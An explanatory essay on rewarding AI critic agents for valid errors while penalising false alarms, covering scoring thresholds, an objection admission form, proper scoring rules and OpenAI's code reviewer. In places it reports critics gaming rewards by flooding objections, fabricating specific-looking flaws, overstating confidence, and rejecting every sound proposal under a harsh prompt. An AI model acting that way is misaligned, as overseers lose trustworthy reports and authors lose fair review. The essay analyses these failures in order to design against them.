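# Rewarding AI critic agents for valid errors without rewarding spurious objections

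## What critic agents do and how they fail

A critic agent is an AI system that looks for errors in a claim, proof, program or research paper produced by a person or another AI system. Research agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) can now carry a study from a first hypothesis to a finished manuscript, and automated reviewing has developed alongside them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe LLM-based peer review as already running at production scale in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

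If a critic is rewarded for every objection, its easiest strategy is to object to everything, and the reader gets trivia, nonexistent errors and untestable doubts. Rewarding agreement or caution more than objections encourages it to keep quiet about real flaws. The design problem is to reward only the objections that are correct and important.

### What a critic receives and returns

In the simplest set-up that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, a model gets only a paper and a one-sentence request to write a referee report. Their own system, Skepthical, has one module that retrieves and reads the cited papers, another that checks equations with computer algebra, another that runs code on the numbers, and a group of LLMs that looks for general problems. In the benchmark from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the critic can open the preprint, the supplementary materials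 and the source code, but by default it can return at most five review items per paper.

A critic agent may return a free-form report, a list of items, or just a verdict with a confidence score. The useful unit in all of these is the objection, an assertion that a particular claim or a step supporting it is wrong.

Take an invented case. An AI-written paper claims that method A beats a baseline, 71.0% to 68.0%, on a test of 10,000 items. A critic returns four objections:

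| Objection | Is it true? | Does it matter to the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of the test items were in A's training data | Yes | Yes |
| An axis in one figure has the wrong label | Yes | No |
| The result "may not generalise" | Nobody can tell as it stands | Unclear |
| The baseline had only half the training steps | No, the appendix shows equal training | It would, if true |

Only the objection about leaked test items is a valid error, meaning an objection that is true and bears on whether the claim holds. Method A got 7,100 items right and the baseline got 6,800, so a leak of 400 items is large enough to put the 300-item lead in doubt. The axis label is a nitpick. The remark about generalising is a generic comment that would fit almost any paper. The complaint about training steps is a false alarm because it asserts an error that does not exist. The wider term "spurious objection" covers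 objections that are false, untestable, or trivial but presented as serious.

### Precision, recall, ground truth and base rate

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are valid. Here it is one in four, or 25%. A scorer who credits any true remark would also count the one about the axis label and get 50%, so a precision figure means little unless you know what counted as valid.

Recall is the share of the real errors that the critic finds. Suppose the paper has a second serious flaw which the critic missed: A's developers tuned its settings on the test items. Recall is then one in two. Nobody could work that out from the critic's report, because the missing error is exactly what the report leaves out. Researchers often combine the two measures into a single score, F1:

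F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the example, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.33. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which a designer may well not want, since missing a leak and wasting an hour of an author's time are not equally bad.

Measuring precision and recall requires ground truth, an independent answer to check objections against, and each usually needs a separate test. To measure precision, *To Err Is Human* (2025) sampled 60 published papers that its AI checker had flagged and had human annotators review all 316 alleged mistakes. To measure recall, it inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the checker caught.

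Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. But Litvak did not measure false positives, so a critic could do very well on a test like this by objecting to every sentence.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewer systems for both error detection and false positives. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also ran each system on clean copies. Skepthical found the most planted errors in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 with a long, structured prompt found the most in machine learning (81.1%). Two small models that their developers had tuned on review data found under 3%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of false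 positives.

That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover every objection a critic raises. Before counting false positives, the pipeline picks out the "clear positives" in each review and sets aside points that are low-confidence or open to interpretation. It would count the false complaint about training steps against a critic, but would probably exclude the remark that the result "may not generalise".

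The base rate is the share of the work under examination that is flawed, and it strongly affects a critic's precision. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 papers are flawed, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 89%. If only 50 are flawed, the same critic flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, and its precision falls to 30%. Precision measured on a set with many errors therefore does not carry over to a set with few, and neither does a reward scheme tuned on the first set.

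### Three meanings of "reward"

People use "reward" for three arrangements which work on different parties.

When a developer scores a critic's output and uses the score as a training signal, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring output more likely. This reinforces whatever the score favours, whether or not the developer intended it. If the score is the number of objections, training will push the critic to find more leaks, but also to raise more complaints about axis labels, more vague doubts and more false objections about baselines.

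A selection rule determines which critic a laboratory deploys, without changing the models themselves. The laboratory might run several critics on a benchmark and deploy the top scorer, or keep one model and choose among prompts. If it chose from Litvak's ranking, it would be selecting on recall alone.

A bounty goes to whoever runs the agent. Offering $100 per objection doesn't change the model's weights, and the model doesn't need to care about money for the bounty to have an effect. It motivates the operator, who picks the model, writes the prompt and decides how many objections to file. Under that bounty, filing all four objections in the example earns the operator $400, while running a careful critic that files only the leak earns $100. Forfeitable deposits also work through the operator, so they can deter only operators who have something to lose.

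### Too lenient by default, too harsh on demand

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) show both failures on one set of research proposals. They started from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose public reviews score soundness separately. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed, labelled those with a mean soundness of 3 or more "high" and those with 2 or less "low", and dropped the rest. An LLM extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, close to the original wording and without the results, and the team checked the extracted statements against the source. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 high and 458 low. The critic reads the hypothesis and plan, writes a justification and chooses a label.

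The labels are proxies because the ICLR reviewers had seen the finished papers. So the team also asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher judging each proposal.

Under an ordinary prompt, the twelve models in the study approved an average of 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. GPT-4o approved 94.5% of the low-soundness proposals. GPT-5.4, the strictest model, still approved 35.4% of them and rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The models also still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that experts had labeled unsound.

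Based on these averages, about 37% of the proposals that the models approved are weak, compared with about 42% of the whole set. A researcher who used such a critic to choose experiments would therefore be only slightly better off than one who ran them all.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the models were reading the plans by taking 100 high-soundness proposals and swapping the datasets and metrics for ones from a different field, so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77.0% to 1.0%, so it does take method into account when the mismatch is gross. These were severe flaws, though, and the team has put off testing data leakage and missing baselines, which are closer to the leak in the invented paper, until a later version.

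Some of the written justifications suggest instead that models may give too little weight to weaknesses they have already found. One proposal claimed that a speech-processing method would be computationally efficient but listed no metric for it. GPT-5.4 noticed the omission, called it important, and still rated the proposal highly sound. Ho and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis based on a few cases.

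Telling critics to be tougher made them reject more sound proposals as well as more weak ones. The team used an aggressive prompt to instruct the models to answer "low" unless the evidence for rigour was clear and compelling. Approval of weak proposals dropped from 74.0% to 19.9%, and approval of sound ones dropped from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals under this prompt.

Ho and colleagues treat soundness as the positive class, so they call a rejected sound proposal a "false negative". For a critic searching for flawed proposals, that rejection is a false alarm. The tougher prompt raised average recall of flawed proposals from 26% to 80% but lowered precision (again calculated from the averages) from about 69% to about 47%. Rejecting every proposal would have given a precision of 42%.

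The harsh critics were probably wrong in most cases, even allowing for reviewers who were too generous. When the team counted only sound proposals whose papers later earned an oral or spotlight slot at the conference, critics given the aggressive prompt still rejected 61.3% of them, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

The aggressive prompt helped in some cases. Claude Opus 4.6 became a better judge under it, rejecting 72.2% of the weak proposals and keeping 66.4% of the sound ones. Against the experts' labels, average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) also rose, from about 49 to about 57. Part of that gain probably comes from the base rate, because a harsh critic is wrong less often when most proposals deserve rejection. The scores of the models that rejected everything imply that the experts judged nearly three in four of their proposals unsound.

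None of this involved a reward in any of the three senses. Ho and colleagues changed an instruction, and for most models this mainly changed the reporting threshold, which is how confident a critic must be before it objects. It did not make the models much better at telling good plans from bad. A reward that only encourages objections might well have the same effect, though the experiment did not test that.

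### A review that left the premise alone

A lenient review can look quite critical. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks taken from published science. Each of the 800 runs was meant to end with a sixth stage in which the agent reviewed its own report, though some runs stopped or crashed before then.

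In one of them, on the history of hereditarian writing, Claude Sonnet 5 argued that diagrams had closed a question, a thesis it took from the source paper. In its review, the agent fairly objected that it had only inferred that the diagrams caused the closure and had no direct evidence of how readers received them. It asked for such evidence. But it never asked whether the whole frame merely echoed the source, although this was the most contestable premise and its own list of alternatives included institutional authority, Carnegie funding and a much larger sample. The run got full marks on every dimension of the task's scoring. If a developer had used that score as a training signal, training would have reinforced the review along with everything else in the run.

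Using an AI judge, Fei and colleagues found a clear lack of adversarial perspective in 306 of the 800 runs and a qualified form of it in 274 more. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge and the experts agreed fairly well overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the team gives no agreement figure for this pattern and treats the family of patterns it belongs to as less certain.

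The judge counted only three cases of invented errors in 800 runs, and the team calls even those borderline. This doesn't show that false alarms are a minor problem, because the agents were reviewing their own work and weren't rewarded for objecting.

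## What an objection must state to be admitted

A scheme can reward valid errors only if someone can tell whether an objection is valid. Nobody can judge "the result may not generalise", because it doesn't identify a particular claim and no observation would contradict it. So before setting rewards, the designer needs an admission rule that lists what a critic must state for an objection to be judged. Studies of machine-written peer reviews show what kinds of objections the rule must exclude.

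### How researchers measure vague criticism

An early measure, from *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021), is the share of a review's negative points that come with evidence. For example, a reviewer who says a paper lacks important references should list them. A review with no negative points scores a perfect 1 by definition, so using this measure as a reward would reward critics for raising no objections.

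Newer studies mostly use rating scales. *ProReviewer* (2026) rates how deeply a criticism engages with the technical substance and whether authors can tell what to improve, where the issue arises and why the criticism is justified. *RbtAct* (2026) rates actionability on a five-point scale. "Improve experiments" gets the lowest mark, while the highest requires a short plan with locations in the paper, parameters or tests, and the outcome that would address the issue. LLMs often do the rating, and they agree with people only moderately. The scoring model in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) reached a weighted kappa with human raters of 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding, which is whether a comment relates to a specific part of the paper.

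Specificity can also be measured by comparing a criticism with those reviewers made of other papers. The score in *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) rises the more the criticism differs from them. Specificity, actionability and grounding do not measure whether an objection is true, so a false one can score well on all three.

### Machine reviews beside human ones

The clearest evidence of generic criticism concerns GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) compares reviews by five LLMs with 6,495 expert reviews of 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. It counts the entities that each review mentions. GPT-4o mentioned about 59% fewer entities than the human reviewers did when describing papers' weaknesses. The human count rose by 50% from good papers to weak ones, while GPT-4o's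 rose by only 5.7%. Complaints that hardly change with a paper's quality can't help much in telling good papers from bad.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) gives examples of GPT-4o requesting comparisons to more datasets without suggesting any, and complaining about clarity without pointing to an unclear statement. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

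Newer systems seem to be less vague but to fail in other ways. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, at the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. It gave no scores or recommendations.

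The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22) and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In the written comments, the most frequent praise was that the AI turned criticisms into revisions authors could carry out. The five most frequent complaints included nitpicking and misreadings, but not vagueness.

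Respondents chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the pooled differences may partly reflect who answered.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* supports the same conclusion. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists also wrote 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI reviewers, and only 24 of these concerned vague or verbose reviews. They complained more often that the AI ignored the norms of the field (54), made harsh or out-of-scope demands (46), or said something was missing when the paper contained it (37). The scientists volunteered these comments, so the counts aren't error rates. The prompt may also have kept complaints about vagueness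 low, because it required a main claim and supporting quotes for every item.

Human reviewers are often vague or wrong too. *A Community's Perspective on the Status and Future of Peer Review* (2017) reports a survey in which software engineering researchers estimated that, on average, about 20% of the reviews they received as authors largely lacked substance and another 10% misunderstood or ignored key aspects of the article. Authors are hardly neutral about reviews of their own work, but ReviewCritique, a dataset that Zou and colleagues used, relies instead on area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee the others. They labelled 1,374 segments of human reviews valid and 364 (about 21%) invalid, counting every kind of fault.

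### Complaints that recur whatever the paper

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review the same 300 ICLR submissions. They grouped the weaknesses raised in these reviews and in the human ones into 14 themes. The models' reviews mentioned weak comparisons with baselines more often than the human reviews did, and computing costs less often. Two of the 14 themes concern thin evidence for generalisation, so many objections resemble "may not generalise".

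*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that nearly all the LLMs studied criticised clarity less than people did and paid more attention to whether a paper gave enough detail for replication. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), the LLMs mainly discussed general qualities such as clarity and generalisability, while human reviewers more often named concrete problems.

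To be admitted, an objection should have to include details that only someone who had read the paper could supply. A critic can guess common complaints without reading the paper and will sometimes be right, since many papers do lack a proper baseline. Sorting complaints by topic doesn't show whether the reviewer named the missing baseline.

### The admission form

These failures suggest a form with five entries. Here it is for the leaked test items in the invented paper about method A:

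1. **The exact claim attacked.** A beats the baseline by three points on the 10,000 test items.
2. **The place in the text.** The results table, and the paragraph that describes A's training data.
3. **The alleged fact.** 400 of the test items were in A's training data.
4. **The consequence if true.** A's lead is only 300 items, so memorised answers could account for all of it.
5. **The observation that would make the critic withdraw.** A search of the training data that fails to find those items, or a similar lead for A on the 9,600 items that remain.

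The first entry matters because some statements in a paper are far more important than others. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to insert contradictions at random points in papers. Some ended up in the abstract's claims and others in minor implementation details, so the team had a model map each paper's statements and count the links between each one and a main claim. A critic can do the same on a small scale by saying which main claim its target supports.

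An objection must state where in the text the problem is, so that the author doesn't have to search for it. On the scale in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), a comment loses marks for groundedness if authors can't confidently tell which part it addresses, even if it specifies what is wrong. The objection must also state the alleged fact, so that the adjudicator can judge whether it is true. Entry four, the claim that would fall if the objection is right, is there to stop nitpicks. A critic who reports a wrong axis label can state the fact and its precise location, but can't name any claim that would fall because of it.

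Existing formats include some of these entries. The AI reviewers of the Nature-family papers had to give a claim and quotes, and Zou and colleagues' critics give a text, a category and a location. The last entry requires the critic to state what would show its own objection to be mistaken. *RbtAct* comes close by giving its top mark for naming the outcome that would address the issue, but authors can "address" a complaint that was wrong to begin with.

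Critics should file each objection on a separate form, because a summary can omit some of them. When Biswas and colleagues tested their system on papers with planted errors, the stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review. Separate forms also make duplicates easier to spot. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same target in about 21% of the pairs of items compared, against about 3% for two human reviewers. If two forms cite the same alleged fact against the same claim, the designer can treat them as one objection.

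A strict form for objections doesn't require a low limit on their number. When the same team raised its GPT-5.4 reviewer's limit from five items to 15, the reviewer found 42% of the strong human criticisms, up from 27%. An AI judge rated about 95% of the reviewer's items correct, significant and well-evidenced under both limits.

### Rewriting "may not generalise"

Suppose that the invented paper's abstract also says that A is better "across domains". A critic might try these versions of the objection:

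| Version | Admit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The result may not generalise." | No | It gives no claim, place or alleged fact. |
| "The lead in the results table may not hold on other datasets." | No | It has a target, but "may" is compatible with any result. |
| "The authors should test on more datasets." | No | It is a request and asserts no error. |
| "A will lose its lead on some dataset." | No | However many datasets the authors try, the critic can point to another. |
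| "The abstract claims a gain across domains, but the data section shows that all 10,000 test items are news articles. The paper has no evidence for any other domain. Withdrawn if the paper or appendix reports a test on one." | Yes | A reader can check every part. |
| "The abstract claims a gain across domains. On legal test set L, A will lead the baseline by less than one point, so the claim fails for legal text. Withdrawn if a run shows a larger lead." | Yes | Somebody can run the test, though the prediction may be wrong. |

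In the first admissible version, the critic asserts that the paper hasn't supported its claim, and in the second, that the claim is false for legal text. The second is a stronger assertion and takes more work to settle. The rules on runnable evidence should determine whether the critic must run the test before filing the objection.

Both versions depend on the words "across domains". If the paper claimed only that A won on this test, the remark about news articles would attack a claim the paper didn't make, and the designer should reject it. Over-demanding objections are common even from careful systems. Of the failures that Zou and colleagues found in their own system, 71.4% were criticisms that had a plausible factual basis but demanded more than the paper's scope required, such as large-scale experiments or many more baselines.

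A critic can also make the last entry useless by setting a condition that no feasible study could meet, such as "Withdrawn if the authors test every domain." Whoever screens the forms should reject such conditions.

### A complete form can still be wrong

The false complaint about the baseline's training would meet the requirements for admission. The critic can name the three-point lead, cite the experiments section, allege that the baseline had half the training steps, explain that this makes the comparison unfair, and promise to withdraw the complaint if the paper reports equal training, which it does in the appendix.

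When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper on future air pollution in China, it objected that the paper did not correct for the known tendency of climate models to underestimate fine-particle pollution there. It quoted the relevant sentence and explained how the bias could distort the projections. An expert replied that the paper describes this correction, with an equation, in lines 489–496. A withdrawal condition, which states what evidence would make the critic drop its objection, might not have stopped Claude from objecting. But it would have made the dispute easy to settle, because the expert would only have had to cite those lines.

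In that study, experts judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct on average, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The other 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear, even though every AI criticism followed a format that required quotes.

More specific criticism isn't necessarily more accurate. Zou and colleagues had three PhD students judge 50 criticisms that matched nothing in the original human reviews. Their own system scored nearly twice as high on specificity as an older one, Reviewer2, but both had the same share of valid criticisms (88.9%). This is weak evidence, because the 50 criticisms were spread over five systems, but it gives no reason to accept specificity in place of accuracy. In *ActReview* (2026), annotators judged separately whether a weakness was really present and whether the proposed fix was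 sound. Two annotators gave identical ratings 81% of the time on the first question and 76% on the second.

Critics may also learn to imitate specificity. If a developer rewards complete forms, training will reinforce completing them by any means, and a model can supply a section number and a withdrawal condition for a flaw it made up. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes a precedent at NeurIPS 2024, where an LLM assistant helped authors comply with a submission checklist but authors could game it with fabricated justifications.

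You and colleagues' remedy is to use AI as an adversarial auditor that produces evidence others can check, and to stop training it to imitate human reviews or predict their scores. They support this with a simple model. A venue receives R claims in a given period, decisive evidence on each costs C, and the community has capacity B for checking. Verification pressure is Λ = RC/B. If Λ is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. Above that they check a share q = 1/Λ and judge the rest by proxies such as benchmark scores or an appearance of technical depth. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then:

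ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true value. Take 1,000 claims that each need two hours of checking, 500 hours of capacity, and r = 4. Reviewers can check a quarter of the claims, and ρ is about 0.55. If checking takes one hour instead of two, they can check half, and ρ rises to about 0.71.

The formula treats every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgment. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, as You and colleagues word their assumption, (1 − q)² should be (1 − q). The two values then become 0.50 and 0.58, so making checking easier still helps, but by less.

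The model also covers incentives: authors divide their effort between being right and looking good, and looking good is rewarded only when nobody checks. If γ is the return on looking good under proxy judgment, and f′(0) is the return on the first bit of effort put into being right, then authors stop trying to be right once (1 − q)γ reaches f′(0). With γ = 1 and f′(0) = 0.6, this happens when reviewers check 40% of claims or fewer (q ≤ 0.4). You and colleagues don't fit their stylised model to data, so the threshold is only an illustration.

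The same reasoning plausibly applies to critics, who would submit a convincing form instead of a polished paper. The form helps if it makes each objection easier to check. That benefit disappears if critics respond by filing many more, or if adjudicators start to accept complete forms without checking them. Designers should therefore not reward critics just for getting an objection admitted.

### Criticism that no test can settle

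Some people will say that a rule like this excludes legitimate criticism. A reviewer who notices a missing control often can't show that the result is wrong, and an implausible assumption may be impossible to test. If critics had to attach a decisive experiment to every objection, they would concentrate on arithmetic slips and ignore weak designs.

An objection about a missing control can be admitted if it attacks the claim that the control would have tested. Suppose a paper credits model A's lead over a baseline to a new training method, but A is also larger, and no run compares models of equal size. The scores may be accurate, so the critic should attack the explanation for them. It should cite the absence of a size-matched run as the alleged fact and name size as the rival explanation that such a run could have ruled out. The critic would withdraw the objection if the paper contained that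 comparison or other evidence that size makes no difference here.

It helps to have critics say whether they are objecting to a claim as "false" or "unsupported". An adjudicator can then uphold an "unsupported" objection without proof that the claim is false, and a critic that has found only a gap in the claim's support can't claim to have refuted the paper.

Objections to assumptions are harder to assess because there may be no feasible way to test the assumption. Suppose a study of drug use at work assumes that employees answered honestly. A critic can still identify the estimate that depends on this assumption, give a reason for doubt specific to the study (for example, that the employer collected the answers), and say which way the estimate would move if the assumption were false. The critic can also name evidence that would weaken the doubt enough for it to withdraw the objection, such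 as proof that the answers were anonymous. The adjudicator then has to judge how plausible the doubt is, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

Machine critics are also most likely to ask for too much when they object that a claim is "unsupported". GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. An expert agreed that the details were absent but called the comment irrelevant, because the research collaboration keeps such material internally and authors aren't expected to publish it. The form would require the critic to say which of the paper's results the missing details put in doubt, and why. A designer who thinks every paper should be reproducible by outsiders can make that a general requirement, so critics don't have to invent it case by case.

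With these allowances, the form could also admit the objection missing from the hereditarian-writing review in Fei and colleagues' study, namely that the report never tested its thesis about diagrams against the rival causes. The critic would withdraw the objection if the report contained evidence that distinguished the thesis from those causes.

Doubts about novelty or importance still won't meet the requirements for admission, and neither will a hunch that something is wrong somewhere in a proof. The designer can provide a box for unrewarded comments so that a human reader can follow these up. But a critic that correctly suspects an error and can't locate it will get no reward, and may stop mentioning its hunches.

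## Setting the reward for a valid error and the penalty for a false alarm

Suppose a critic receives a reward b for each objection an adjudicator rules valid, a penalty c for each one ruled invalid, and nothing for staying silent. Nitpicks count as invalid, since otherwise the critic could easily earn rewards by raising them. Assume for now that the adjudicator is always right.

### The reporting threshold

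If an objection has probability p of being valid, filing it earns on average:

pb − (1 − p)c

This is more than zero, and so beats silence, when:

p > c / (b + c)

With a reward of b = 1 for a valid error and no penalty for a false alarm, the threshold is 0, so any objection with any chance of being valid is worth filing. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 4 raises it to 80%.

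Take the invented paper about method A. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that test items leaked into the training data, 60% sure that A's developers tuned its settings on the test items, and 30% sure that the baseline had half the training steps. The first two suspicions are right and the last is wrong, but the critic doesn't know that. Its average earnings from filing each objection would be:

| Objection | Confidence | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 4 |
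|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Settings tuned on the test items | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Baseline undertrained | 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

With no penalty for false alarms, the critic reports all three objections. With a penalty of 1, it reports the two real flaws and drops the false alarm. With a penalty of 4, it reports only the leak and omits the tuning flaw.

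Without a penalty, a critic can also increase its reward by submitting many weak objections. Twenty guesses with a 5% chance each earn 1 on average, as much as one objection that is certain to be valid, and somebody has to read all twenty. With c = 0.25, the one correct guess expected among the twenty earns 1 and the nineteen wrong ones lose 4.75, for an average loss of 3.75. The threshold at that penalty is only 20%, so a critic still gains on average by reporting a suspicion that has a 25% chance of being right. Any penalty above about 0.053 makes 5% guesses lose on average, so a designer who only wants to stop flooding doesn't need a harsh penalty.

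The threshold applies both to a model in training and to an operator seeking a bounty, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the critic's confidence estimates are. If a critic is 90% sure of objections that turn out to be valid 60% of the time, it will keep filing them under a penalty of 4 and lose an average of 1 point on each.

### Why a high penalty buys silence

A critic that files nothing always receives zero reward, so it does best to file nothing when its strongest suspicion falls below the threshold, however serious the suspected flaw is.

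A high penalty also reduces the incentive to look for errors. Suppose an operator can spend computing time worth 0.3 on a search that will produce an objection with an 85% chance of being valid. With b = 1 and c = 1, the objection earns 0.70 on average, so the search is worthwhile. With c = 4 it earns only 0.25, so the search isn't worthwhile, even though 85% is above the threshold. Doubling both b and c would raise the average to 0.50 and make the search worthwhile again, without changing the threshold, which depends only on their ratio.

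If only one in ten of a model's objections is valid early in training, each objection loses 0.8 on average at c = 1, and the model may learn to stop objecting before it learns to find valid errors. A developer could start with a low penalty and raise it as precision improves.

A critic's net reward also depends on the base rate of flawed papers. Suppose the critic that flags 80% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones reviews 1,000 papers. If 500 are flawed and c = 1, it earns 400 for valid flags and loses 50 for false ones. If only 50 are flawed, it earns 40 and loses 95, so its operator would switch it off and lose the 40 valid warnings. Lowering c to 0.25 would give it a net reward of about 16 in this second case, and it would stay in use.

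The critic should stay in use only if catching 40 flawed papers is worth 95 false alarms. That depends on how much a false alarm hurts readers and how much a valid objection helps them, and the penalty should reflect both. If a false alarm wastes an hour and a valid objection saves four, the penalty for a false alarm, c, should be a quarter of the reward for a valid error, b.

### Paying for honest confidence

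With a fixed reward and penalty, the reader learns very little about how sure the critic is. At c = 1, the critic files objections it believes at 51% and at 99%, and the reader can't tell them apart. The designer can instead require the critic to state its confidence q in each objection and reward it using a proper scoring rule, which gives the critic its highest average reward when it states the probability it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950.

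A version that suits critics pays 2q − q² if the objection is valid and charges q² if it isn't. For a critic whose real belief is p, the average is:

2pq − q²

The critic's average reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals its actual confidence p, where the average is p². A critic that is 60% sure about the tuning averages 0.36 if it says so, but only 0.27 if it claims either 90% or 30%. The rule works like a series of bets, one for every threshold between 0 and 1, with the critic accepting each bet whose threshold is below its stated confidence.

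Stating a confidence of zero earns zero, the same as silence. Twenty honest guesses at 5% earn 0.05 in total, instead of the 1 they earned with no penalty. A version that scored each objection as 1 minus the squared error would instead award almost 1 for every objection that the critic correctly marked as almost certainly wrong, so the best strategy would be to file thousands of them.

Honest reporting also depends on the critic, or its operator, aiming for the highest average reward. If a laboratory runs fifty critics and deploys only the top scorer, exaggeration may again be the better strategy, because an overconfident critic with a lucky run can outscore a well-calibrated one.

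### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a critic that OpenAI trained as part of its programming models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code, and it can read the rest of the repository and run programs. The team wants comments that maximise:

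P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment prevents. Compared with the simple rule, the formula adds the cost of checking, which the reader pays whether or not the comment is right. The threshold becomes:

P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Say catching a bug now saves 600 minutes later, a comment about it takes 30 minutes to check, and a false alarm does a further 60 minutes' worth of damage. The comment is then worth making at any confidence above about 14%. With the same damage from a false alarm, a comment that saves two minutes and takes five to check would need a confidence of 65/62, which is above 100%, so it's never worth making. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. Because C_saved differs from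 bug to bug, the formula takes into account a comment's consequences as well as its correctness.

Checking whether an objection is valid can take a long time. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled several comments on her own old code that she first thought were wrong. She discovered that the reviewer was right only after investigating for an hour. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. A reward scheme that relied on the code author's first reaction would therefore penalise some valid objections.

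By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every internal one at OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the pull requests generated entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

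These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure precision, because an author may postpone a valid fix or make a needless change because that's quicker than arguing. They don't measure recall either. If 52.7% of comments were correct, and false alarms did no harm beyond the time spent checking them, a correct comment would have to save at least 1.9 times as much time as it takes to check a comment for the reviewer to break even.

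### Precision for readers, recall for training

Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in the deployed reviewer because developers bypass tools that are slow or noisy. The reviewer also has to infer the developer's intent, often from an incomplete specification, so many of the issues it could raise would come from misreading that intent.

They favour recall for the automated checks that grade code during training, because no developer has to read each alarm, and a mistake that the checks miss can earn a reward and become more common. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they need to infer less about what the developer wanted.

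A reviewer that rarely comments can tempt developers to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and OpenAI's team calls over-reliance a serious risk. Where one missed bug could be disastrous, a developer may gladly read ten false alarms to avoid it. OpenAI therefore lets developers adjust the reviewer with written instructions, from reporting only certain, critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

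False alarms also do harm in training, because they penalise correct code. The team warns that a model that over-optimises for the checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. It concludes that using a single verifier for both jobs risks failing at both, and treats the deployed reviewer as a separate training task.

By the same reasoning, the penalty for a research critic would depend on how the critic is used. Authors checking their own draft might choose c = 0.25, because a false alarm wastes only their own time. A journal that prints objections next to a published paper should probably choose a value closer to 4.

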